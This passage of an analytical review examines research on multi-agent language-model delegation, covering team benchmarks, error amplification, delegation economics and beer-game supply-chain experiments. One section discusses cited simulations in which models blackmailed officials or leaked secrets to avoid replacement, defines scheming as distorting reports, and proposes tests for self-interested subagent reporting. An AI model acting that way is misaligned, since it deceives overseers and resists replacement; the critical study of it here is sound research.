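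All the systems had the same prompts, tools and total number of iterations, so each agent in a team got fewer iterations than a single agent. Kim and colleagues report that they also matched reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But they report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the centralized system, although the two succeeded almost equally often (46.6 and 46.3 percent of the time). These figures imply that the centralized system used about three times as many tokens, so the researchers can't have matched all the tokens. Some of the teams' gains may therefore come from extra computing.

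The table shows the single agent's success rate and how much it changed, in relative terms, with two kinds of team:

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
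| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

In the financial tasks, an orchestrator could give regulatory news to one agent, company filings to another and the effects on operations to a third, and each could work without the others' results. The decentralized and hybrid systems also gained more than 70 percent on these tasks. Averaged over all the tasks and teams, however, the change was −0.3 percent.

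The planning tasks had little work to divide, and all four kinds of team did worse on them than a single agent. Performance fell by 39.1 percent with the hybrid system, 41.5 percent with the decentralized one, 50.3 percent with the centralized one and 70 percent with the independent one. In one example, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The centralized system assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two agents were unnecessary, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

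These falls came from dividing a job that should have stayed whole. An orchestrator that could decide to do the work itself might have avoided most of them. None of the four teams was arranged in a line, so the experiment doesn't directly measure what happens when each agent passes its work to the next. Tran and Kiela's sequential system was a line, and on average it did worse than a single agent at every usable budget.

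Kim and colleagues found some evidence that a hub catches mistakes. Agents working alone left out necessary context in 15.8 to 25.2 percent of cases, compared with 8.3 percent in centralized systems and 24.1 percent in independent ones. Logical contradictions also fell from between 12.3 and 18.7 percent to 9.1 percent with a hub. But more communication didn't always help. The hybrid system averaged 44.3 turns, compared with 27.7 for the centralized system and 7.2 for the single agent, and it had coordination failures most often.

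They also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. This threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94 percent of 16 combinations of model and task set in the two newer sets. The statistical support is weaker than they suggest. Their regression represents this effect as an interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents, and that term fails their stricter tests. The term for the single agent's success rate passes, but it shows only that teams do better on tasks that are easier for one agent. There are also exceptions to the threshold, such as the decentralized system's 5.6 percent gain on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9 percent of the time.

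Their statistical model correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87 percent of combinations held out from the fitting, but it explains only about 37 percent of the variation in success. When they tested it on newer AI models, its predictions for teams were off by 6.1 percentage points on average. That test used only the web research tasks, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds for newer AI models in general.

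### Whether errors can grow 17-fold

The best-known numbers in Kim and colleagues' study are its error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralized systems, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for centralized ones. They appear to contradict a theorem in Banu's *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) that limits amplification to the number of agents. The teams in the study's main comparison had at most four agents, so all four factors exceed the theorem's limit.

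Banu assumes that *n* agents each do a separate part, that each part fails independently with probability *p*, and that one bad part ruins the result. The result fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is at most *np*, because the chance that at least one part fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the amplification (the result's failure rate divided by *p*) is at most *n*. If a hub catches each error with probability *d*, the limit becomes *n*(1 − *d*). For example, if three agents each fail 10 percent of the time, the result fails 27.1 percent of the time, an amplification of 2.71. A hub that catches half of the errors lowers the failure rate to about 14.3 percent.

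In the revised version, Kim and colleagues define the 17.2 as the extra computing that coordination failures cause, which they estimate from the tokens in the agents' records. Their separate measure of the ratio of failure rates lies between about 1.1 and 1.3. Their overall success rates imply a similar ratio for independent agents, which failed 63 percent of the time, compared with 53.4 percent for the single agent, a ratio of 1.18. Even a team that always failed would have a ratio of only 1.87. Banu warns against putting 17.2 into his formula but still mistakenly describes it as a ratio of failure rates.

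So the 17.2 figure neither contradicts nor supports the theorem, and it doesn't mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the systems, the amplification factor had no significant effect on success.

The theorem shows less about teams than it appears to, because it compares the chance of failing at a job with *n* parts to a single agent's chance of failing at one part. In the example, one agent doing all three parts, with the same 10 percent risk on each, would also fail 27.1 percent of the time. Dividing the work makes the result less reliable only if it raises the risk on each part or adds mistakes when the agents combine the parts.

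Agents that all do the same part have the opposite effect. If three agents answer the same question, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the majority answer is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. The independent system in the experiment didn't get this benefit, because its final step didn't compare the answers or put them to a vote.

Parallel work can also save time. In another of Banu's examples, three reviews take eight minutes each, and assigning and combining them takes two minutes in total. One agent needs 24 minutes, while three agents and a coordinator need ten. If each review depends on the one before, the agents have to wait for one another, and the extra handoffs only add time.

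### Why developers may add too many links

The people who build a chain may prefer more links than is best, even if the best number is known. Hoshino's *The Price of Over-Delegation* models developers who decide where to divide a sequential workflow between agents. Handoffs have costs, including lost context, audits and unclear responsibility, and a regulator sets the share γ that developers bear. Hoshino proves that when γ is below 1, developers create too many links.

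A reconstruction with simple numbers shows why, although Hoshino's own functions may differ. Suppose *k* handoffs add 8√*k* in value through specialization, and each one subtracts 2. The joint value is then 8√*k* − 2*k*. One more handoff adds about 4/√*k* through specialization, so the joint value is highest when 4/√*k* = 2. This gives *k* = 4 and a joint value of 8.

Developers who receive all the benefits but bear only a share γ of the costs stop when 4/√*k* = 2γ, which gives *k* = 4/γ². If they bear 80 percent, they use 6.25 handoffs on average, and the joint value falls to 7.5. If they bear half, they use 16, and the joint value falls to zero. In general, the fraction of the best joint value that they lose is:

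(1/γ − 1)²

This formula contains neither the 8 nor the 2, so making the agents more productive or the handoffs cheaper doesn't change the fraction lost. Hoshino's result has the same property.

The reconstruction treats *k* as a continuous number and all the developers as one. Treating the developers as one is justified because Hoshino's model is an exact potential game, which means that when any developer changes its own choice, a single function changes by exactly as much as that developer's payoff. Developers who each pursue their own payoff therefore move toward a peak of that function, and with a continuous number of handoffs there is only one equilibrium inside the allowed range.

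The regulator still shouldn't always make developers bear the full cost. Near γ = 1, the lost fraction is roughly (1 − γ)², so the last bit of liability prevents very little loss. If enforcement costs *e*γ, minimizing 8(1 − γ)² + *e*γ gives 1 − γ = *e*/16, and the remaining loss from excess handoffs is *e*²/32. This matches Hoshino's finding that the loss grows with the square of enforcement cost.

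Whether developers use too many or too few handoffs depends on who gets the benefits. If developers received only half the value of specialization and bore 80 percent of the costs, they would use too few. The model applies best to a developer who gets the savings from delegating while customers bear the cost of tracing what went wrong.

### Choosing an agent that may delegate again

So far, we have assumed that whoever builds the chain decides where it ends. In an open market, an agent that accepts a task may pass it on. Tomašev and colleagues list four options for such an agent: do the task alone, give it to a subagent whose abilities are known, use another agent that has earned trust, or try one it has never worked with. A new agent may fail at the task, but it may also turn out to be a better partner for later ones.

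Learning which agent to delegate to by trying them is what statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. *Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation* (Oren, 2023) shows how the usual methods go wrong when the chosen agent can delegate again. Suppose agent A can choose B or C. B passes its tasks to D or E, while C always uses F. If B happens to use D and fails, and C then succeeds, a standard method makes A favor C, even though E might be the best agent of all.

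Under Oren's methods, A instead evaluates B by the agents that might end up doing the work. One of these methods extends Thompson sampling. For each possible final agent, the program randomly draws a plausible success rate based on that agent's record. It passes the highest rate back up the chain, and A chooses the branch with the highest one. An agent with a short record sometimes gets a high draw, so A still chooses its branch from time to time.

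In simulations with 10, 20 and 50 agents, this method consistently beat ordinary Thompson sampling. But UCB, a standard alternative that adds a bonus for uncertainty, did worse when it looked ahead along the whole chain, because it used too many tasks for exploration. In networks with few choices, looking ahead made almost no difference.

Passing back the highest value assumes that B will choose well. Suppose D succeeds 30 percent of the time, E 90 percent and F 70 percent. If B always picks E, A should choose B. If B picks D half the time and E the other half, a task given to B succeeds only 60 percent of the time, and A should choose C. A therefore needs to predict how B chooses as well as what B's partners can do. Oren also assumes that A can see who did the work. In practice, B might take credit for E's successes and blame D for failures.

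Afanador, Oren and Baptista (2018), in *Delegating via Quitting Games*, had earlier treated B's decision as a move in a quitting game, where each player can continue or quit and the game ends as soon as somebody quits. An agent continues by passing the task on and quits by doing it. Each agent compares the expected reward from doing the task with the expected reward from delegating it, given what the others are likely to do. In their simulations, this approach found good partners faster and reached better results than three bandit methods that ignored later delegation.

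In both studies, agents pass on a single task whole, and neither study includes a loss at each handoff. Such a loss would favor shorter chains. With a 3 percent loss per handoff, an agent two handoffs away would have to succeed at least 3.1 percent more often, in relative terms, to be as good a choice as one that A can reach directly.

### Which parts to keep

An agent can also delegate some parts of a job and keep the rest. *Partial Routing* (Arya and Jain, 2026) tested a way to decide which parts to delegate. An expensive lead model and a cheap worker model each first did the same practice jobs alone. Another model divided their records into recurring subtasks, such as planning, database design and testing, and a judge compared the quality of the two models' work on each subtask.

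The method then calculates a score for every subtask:

*D* = δ × saving − (1 − δ) × risk

The saving is the fraction of the lead's cost that the worker would save. The risk is the average of the typical and the worst loss of quality, and δ sets the weight of the saving. The lead's instructions are to delegate a subtask if *D* is at least 0.15, keep it if *D* is −0.15 or less, and otherwise use its judgment. It always does the planning and the final wrap-up itself.

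Arya and Jain tested the method on ten web applications from a benchmark called ViBench and on 23 jobs from Terminal-Bench 4.0:

| Method | ViBench score | Terminal-Bench passes | Cost per ViBench application | Cost per Terminal-Bench job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead alone | 70.2 | 54.3% | $0.83 | $1.17 |
| Lead alone with a list of subtasks | 68.9 | 58.7% | $0.50 | $0.99 |
| Lead delegates without guidance | 75.6 | 54.3% | $0.59 | $1.07 |
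| Lead delegates with guidance, δ = 0.75 | 78.5 | 60.9% | $0.67 | $1.19 |
| Worker alone | 46.9 | 8.7% | $0.20 | $0.39 |

A lead with a much weaker worker did better than the lead alone, unlike most of the teams in Kim and colleagues' study. The lead could decide when to delegate, and because the worker used the same files, less of the work had to fit into a message. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks were different. Kim and colleagues also found that, on web research, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one.

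The method's careful quality scores may matter less than they seem to. On ViBench, the worker was at least 61 percent cheaper on every subtask. At δ = 0.75, even the greatest possible risk would leave a score of 0.75 × 0.61 − 0.25 = 0.21, which is enough for delegation. In the most successful setting, the lead's instructions were therefore to delegate everything except planning, the wrap-up and one subtask with too little data, which was left to the lead's judgment. More cautious settings, in which quality did affect the instructions, scored lower.

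The gains are also small in absolute numbers. Each method had 46 attempts at Terminal-Bench jobs, and the guided lead passed three more than the lead alone and one more than the lead with a list of subtasks. Arya and Jain's firm invests in Replit, whose users' requests supplied the ViBench tasks.

On ViBench, guided delegation with a stronger lead, GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6 Luna as the worker scored 88.2 in a single run. This was 5.2 points lower than the lead scored alone, at 37 percent of the cost. Whether that raises the joint value depends on how much those 5.2 points are worth to the owner.

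## Whether language-model agents behave as the theory assumes

The theory assumes that each agent in a chain pursues the goal its delegator set, works out how later agents will respond to its choices, and makes good use of what it knows about earlier agents. Experiments with language models give some evidence on all three assumptions, but most of it comes from supply-chain games and research tasks rather than ordinary delegation.

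### Conflicting goals or poor coordination

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that economics already has the right model for a supervising agent that delegates to others. In a principal-agent problem, the agent has information that the principal can't easily observe and goals that differ from the principal's. The result is agency loss, the gap between what the principal intended and what it gets.

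The claim about private information is plausible, because a supervisor usually sees only a subagent's report. The supervisor could ask to read the full record of the subagent's work, but its context is limited, and reading everything would remove much of the reason for delegating. Even the full record might not be enough, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

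The claim about conflicting goals needs more evidence. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. They define scheming as deliberately withholding or distorting information to advance a goal that conflicts with the principal's. Misbehaving now and hiding it is moral hazard. Behaving well until it has gained enough trust to misbehave is adverse selection, in which an agent conceals what type of agent it is. They consider both rational responses to imperfect monitoring.

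The simulations show that models can act against a principal, but the researchers built the conflict into the scenario. The simulations therefore don't measure how often a subagent asked to search files or fix a bug has a goal of its own. Rauba and colleagues report no experiment that measures this.

Rauba and colleagues answer the objection that language models may not maximize anything. They argue that the assumption of maximizing behavior suits models better than it suits people, because developers train models to optimize an objective. But a model trained on an objective may still pursue it badly, or pursue something else after training. Rauba and colleagues also concede that it's unclear what a contract between two models would be, which makes it hard to apply remedies such as bonuses or tournaments.

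Poor coordination could also explain these failures. The agents may be pursuing the goals they were given, but the instructions are unclear, the handoffs leave out something important, or nobody checks the result. The losses in TeamGym and in Chu and Shen's experiments fit this explanation, since those teams could fail without any agent having a conflicting goal.

Both explanations involve private information, so finding that an agent withheld a fact doesn't settle the matter. It would be more informative to change one condition at a time:

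| Change to the system | If coordination is the problem | If conflicting goals are the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Give every agent a complete handoff | Failures fall | Failures continue unless the extra information exposes them |
| Tell the agent that nobody will check its work | Little changes | Failures rise |
| Reverse which answer benefits the agent | Errors stay the same | Errors move to the other answer |

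The last test best separates self-interested reporting from mistakes. Suppose a subagent compares two programs and knows that its owner will replace it if the first one wins. If it reports too favorably on the second, it may have made a mistake. But if the owner would instead replace it only if the second wins, and its reports then favor the first, a mistake is a much less likely explanation.

### Games that test anticipation

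The proof by backward induction requires each agent to predict its successors correctly. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, using DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Two agents played firms selling the same product. In each of ten rounds, both chose a quantity without knowing the other's choice, and the price fell as the total quantity rose. Their quantities approached the Nash equilibrium. When three firms with different costs competed, quantities varied more but stayed near the equilibrium.

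For example, if two firms face a price of 100 minus the total quantity and have no production costs, each sells 33.3 units at the equilibrium, and together they earn about 2,222. If each sold 25, they would earn 2,500 together. So the agents pursued their own firms' profits and, as the theory predicts, gave up some joint profit.

But a firm can reach this equilibrium by adjusting to the results of earlier rounds, without predicting anything. A better test of anticipation would have one firm choose first and show its choice to the other. The second firm would then earn the most by selling half of what the first leaves of the 100 units. A first firm that anticipated this would sell 50 and earn 1,250, while one that expected the second to sell 33.3 regardless would also sell 33.3 and earn 1,111.

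*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeats nine published experiments with language models, including a game with this order of moves. A manufacturer sees a private demand forecast and sends a message to a supplier, which then decides how much capacity to build. The manufacturer wants plenty of capacity whatever the forecast, so standard theory predicts that its message will carry no information and that the supplier will ignore it. The hypothesis in the original experiment was that people's messages would instead follow the forecasts and that suppliers would respond to them.

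The models included GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Qwen, and their prompts followed the instructions given to the human participants. Across the nine experiments, the models often reproduced the direction and statistical significance of the human results, but the spread of their answers differed. This suggests that they imitate typical human choices more than they solve games from the last move backward. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't use reasoning models, and the models' training data may have included accounts of the original experiments.

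### The beer game

The beer game tests the assumptions together. Its four players are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory in a supply chain. Each week, the factory decides how much to make, and each of the others decides how much to order from the next player up the chain. Players pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't fill yet. Shipments usually take two weeks. The players can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the classic version, all four want the lowest total cost for the chain.

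Unlike agents in a delegation chain, the players in the game keep taking turns, but the handoff is similar. Each player orders goods, and that order is the next player's only clue about demand, so the information structure is non-classical.

Small changes in customer demand typically cause larger swings in orders at each step up the supply chain. Economists call this the bullwhip effect. One cause is that players forget about goods they have ordered but not received.

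Suppose a retailer has sold 4 cases a week and keeps 12 in stock. Customers then start buying 8 a week, and the wholesaler always delivers after two weeks. One retailer orders that week's demand plus whatever its stock is short of 12. Another counts both its stock and the goods on the way, and orders enough to bring the total to 28, which covers 12 in stock and two weeks of sales. They place these orders:

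| Week after demand rises | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores goods on the way | 12 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Counts goods on the way | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The first retailer orders the missing cases again before they arrive, ends up with too many, and then stops ordering. Its orders keep swinging between 0 and 16 even though customers always buy 8. The second retailer places one large order and has 12 cases in stock again by the third week.

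The retailer's order of 16 is sensible, but it can still start a bullwhip effect. If the wholesaler takes 16 to be the new weekly demand, it will order far too much. To avoid this, it needs either to see what customers are buying or to work out why the retailer ordered 16.

### How language models play it

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had language models play all four roles for 25 weeks. Customers bought 4 cases in each of the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. The researchers ran every setup 30 times:

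| Model in all four roles | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

They compared these results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the game in teams. They report that GPT-5 mini's costs were 33 percent lower than the students' and untrained Qwen's were 77 percent lower. These percentages are only approximate, because with the averages in the table, the first implies a student cost of about 5,900 and the second about 6,900. Older models' costs were roughly twice the students'.

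Agents can do better than students and still fall well short of the team optimum. The trained Qwen agents are a more useful comparison because they too saw only local information while playing, and they averaged a cost of 952. The best possible cost may be even lower, so untrained Qwen's average cost was at least 66 percent higher than necessary, and GPT-5 mini's was at least four times as high as it needed to be.

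The agents didn't always follow their instructions. Microsoft's Phi-4 and one version of DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than 25 percent of cases. When Long and colleagues told agents to minimize the weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of total costs, costs fell by 44 percent with GPT-4o mini and 33 percent with GPT-4.1 mini, but barely changed with more advanced models. The new wording gave the older models no new reward, so their higher costs under the original wording probably came more from unclear instructions than from conflicting goals.

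Agents that all follow an instruction to be careful can also make the whole chain less stable. Wang and colleagues told agents in another beer game to avoid risk, accept risk or balance the costs of holding too much and too little stock. Agents that avoided risk ordered extra stock, which produced the largest swings further up the chain. Agents that balanced the two costs produced the smallest swings.

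*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* by Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for the mistake that the first retailer made. In their version, customer demand was a random whole number from 0 to 8 each week. They used DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 as basic models and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 as reasoning models, and played each setup 32 times, with each game lasting 20 weeks. They estimated how much an agent reduced its order for each extra case in stock and for each extra case on the way. An agent that counts both properly would reduce its order by the same amount for either. In every setup, the agents responded less to cases on the way than to cases in stock, as people do.

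They therefore neglected the results of their own earlier orders, although they had this information. Orders swung more widely further up the chain with all four models, and replacing one basic model with a reasoning model didn't remove this effect.

### Why identical games end differently

Results varied widely between runs. In one of the 30 games, GPT-5 mini's cost was 8,644, more than twice its average, although customers bought the same amounts as in the other 29. Long and colleagues call the growth of such differences agent bullwhip. They measure how much an agent's order for a given week varies between identical games. With Qwen, this variation was small for the retailer, larger for the wholesaler and largest for the distributor and factory, and it grew over the weeks.

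The variance of an agent's orders has two parts, one caused by changes in demand and one by the agent's own inconsistency:

Var(order) = Var(average order for each demand pattern) + average of Var(order within a demand pattern)

For example, suppose two demand patterns are equally likely. An agent orders 8 or 12 under the first and 18 or 22 under the second, each half the time. Its average orders are 10 and 20, so demand accounts for a variance of 25. Its inconsistency adds 4, for a total of 29. Better information about demand could reduce the 25 but might not reduce the 4.

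To isolate the second part, Long and colleagues kept customer demand at 4 every week. Orders still varied between runs, and the variation grew further up the chain. They then asked the model for each order 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer. This didn't make the games noticeably more alike, so the differences can't have come only from random word choices.

A bad ordering rule can make even a tiny error persist. If the retailer in the example accidentally orders one case too many but counts goods already on the way, it orders one case fewer the next week, which corrects the error. If it ignores those goods, its later orders are one case too high or too low in two out of every three weeks for the rest of the game. Voting can make the first mistake rarer, but a retailer that ignores goods on the way will still prolong any mistake it makes.

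A simple limit on spending helped more, reducing average costs by 25 percent with GPT-5 mini and 41 percent with Llama 4 Maverick. In one comparison, it lowered Qwen's costs by only 3 percent. In another, where agents could spend up to twice total customer demand, it lowered them by 22 percent and cut the highest cost by 45 percent. The agents don't need to predict one another better for the limit to work, but whoever sets it needs a reasonable estimate of demand. If demand rises unexpectedly, a tight limit will also prevent necessary orders.

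### What happens when agents see more

Long and colleagues also gave the chain an orchestrator that had access to all the information and passed on selected facts but made no decisions. When it shared what customers were buying that week with every agent, average costs fell by 38 percent with GPT-4o mini, 25 percent with Llama 4 Maverick, 18 percent with GPT-5 mini and 7 percent with Qwen.

Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied lowered GPT-4o mini's costs by 69 percent, but the more advanced models did worse than with the current week's demand alone. Information about stock and goods on the way helped little and often increased the swings. As in TeamGym, extra information sometimes made decisions worse, contrary to the third assumption.

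Jiang and colleagues got a better result from showing agents the stock and unfilled orders at other stages. They measured the variance of orders. The table gives medians because a few extreme games raised the averages:

| Players in all four roles | Without shared information | With shared information |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
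| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People, University of Texas at Dallas | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People, University of Wisconsin–Madison | 30.9 | 19.8 |

Customer demand had a variance of about 6.7, so even the steadiest group amplified it. The two studies may disagree about the value of stock information because they used different models and demand patterns, and one measured costs while the other measured variance. Their results don't support a general rule to share either more or less information.

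Jiang and colleagues also replaced one basic model with a reasoning model. When the agents did not share information, upgrading the wholesaler, distributor or factory lowered that agent's cost but raised the total cost of the chain. Each agent's task in this version of the game was to minimize its own cost, so the upgraded agent did what it was supposed to do, although Jiang and colleagues call the behavior self-interested. The result is better evidence that a capable agent will pursue a badly chosen goal it has been given than that it has a hidden goal.

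This pattern disappeared when information was shared, even though each agent's goal stayed the same. Total cost was lowest with shared information and four reasoning models. So poor information must have contributed to the original loss. Individual goals may also have contributed, but the experiment didn't test this because it had no version in which the same agents minimized the chain's total cost.

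### Training agents for the joint result

If agents predict one another badly, training them together might teach them to coordinate. Long and colleagues trained Qwen on many beer games. The training made decisions more likely when they were followed by lower costs than in the other games, and less likely when they were followed by higher costs. One model learned from all four roles, and separate copies then played using only local information. The training games had random demand, unlike the final test game, so the model didn't simply memorize the right orders.

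This training reduced the average cost from 1,585 to 952. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the chain did worse than it had with no training. They attribute the difference to feedback from the whole system.

However, the version that reached 952 judged each decision by the same agent's own costs from that week onward, not by a shared reward. Long and colleagues also tried rewards based on the chain's total cost, which did less well. The comparison with separate models therefore shows the benefit of learning one policy from all four roles, not of sharing a reward. A role's own later costs may have been a clearer signal, because the total also reflects the other three agents' mistakes.

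Lan and colleagues used a different kind of training for SearchSwarm. They gave models detailed instructions for delegating and had them answer research questions. A main agent had to tell each subagent why its task mattered, what was already known and which directions had failed. Subagents had to cite sources for their conclusions. The researchers kept the main agent's record only if its final answer was right, and a subagent's record only if the main agent had succeeded. They then trained a model to imitate the records they had kept.

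As with a shared reward, an agent's work counts as good or bad depending on the final answer, so credit is hard to assign. The method discards an excellent subagent report if the main agent misuses it, and may keep a poor one if the main agent recovers from it. It also learns only from successes and never directly compares them with failures. Because it is supervised learning, the convergence results for shared-reward reinforcement learning don't apply.

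On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the trained model scored 68.1, compared with 43.4 for the model it started from. With the same delegation instructions but no training, the original model never called a subagent, even though it had no apparent goal that conflicted with delegating. DeepSeek V3.2, a larger model, could use the instructions without training. On 200 of the questions, it scored 47.7 in the original single-agent setup, 50.0 with only the delegation tool and 57.7 with the full instructions.

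Some of SearchSwarm's improvement came from training that made the model a better researcher on its own. On the same 200 questions, the trained model scored 52.0 with delegation switched off, about 8.5 points above the original model's 43.5. Delegation seems to account for roughly the other 16 points, but it also gave the system fresh contexts and more room to work. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of similar size that managed its context in another way, scored 67.9, almost the same as SearchSwarm.

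The trained main agent did some of the work itself as well as delegating. On GAIA, a set of questions that require several tools, 26 percent of its actions opened a particular web page and only 11 percent started a search. Lan and colleagues explain that it often opened the sources its subagents cited to check their conclusions. Such checking is useful when agents may be wrong.

In *History Matters*, Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) trained a central program to assign each school mathematics problem to one of three language models: Nemotron 3 Ultra, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, in descending order of strength and cost. The language models themselves didn't learn, and the program used answers that the researchers had stored beforehand. Its reward combined correct answers with the costs of solving problems and passing them on.

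| Method | Score | Correct answers | Cost per 32 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the strongest model | 23.9 | 97.1% | $0.063 |
| Learned choice along a fixed chain | 27.6 | 98.2% | $0.033 |
| Learned choice with free delegation | 25.2 | 96.1% | $0.043 |

The fixed chain allowed three routes, each ending with a different model. Free delegation allowed 189 combinations, including several models answering at once, but gave worse results, which suggests that the program had trouble finding the good combinations.

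The accuracy of the fixed chain probably depends on the test's rules. The program could make up to three attempts at a problem, and it could try another model whenever stored labels showed that an answer was wrong. A real system often wouldn't know that the first answer was wrong. The cost saving is easier to believe, although the researchers set the prices themselves.

Lu and colleagues examined what happens when an agent can respond to how another has treated it. In their example, agent A can first give up 0.1 to give B a benefit of 1. Later, B can give A a benefit of 9 without giving anything up. If B helps A only when A has helped B, A helps, and on average A ends with 8.9 and B with 6. If B can't base its choice on what A did, B never gets more than 5 in equilibrium.

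This cooperation is fragile because agents must have a reason to act on the history as well as know it. B is willing to return the favor because doing so doesn't lower its payoff. If it did, even slightly, a B that cared only about its own payoff would refuse at the last step. A would foresee this and wouldn't help.

Lu and colleagues then tested two simple learning programs, which weren't language models, over 20 turns. On its turn, each program could give up 1 unit of reward to give the other 100. Each learned from its own rewards. Neither ever helped, so both earned nothing, as backward induction predicts. When the programs could pay each other in a separate currency, each helped on all 10 of its turns and earned 10 × 100 − 10 × 1 = 990.

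The payments worked because a contract required the program that received one to help. The programs therefore didn't learn to trust each other, and the one that could pay effectively decided whether the other helped. An owner of both programs could train them on their combined reward instead of using payments, since each act of help would add 99 to the total.
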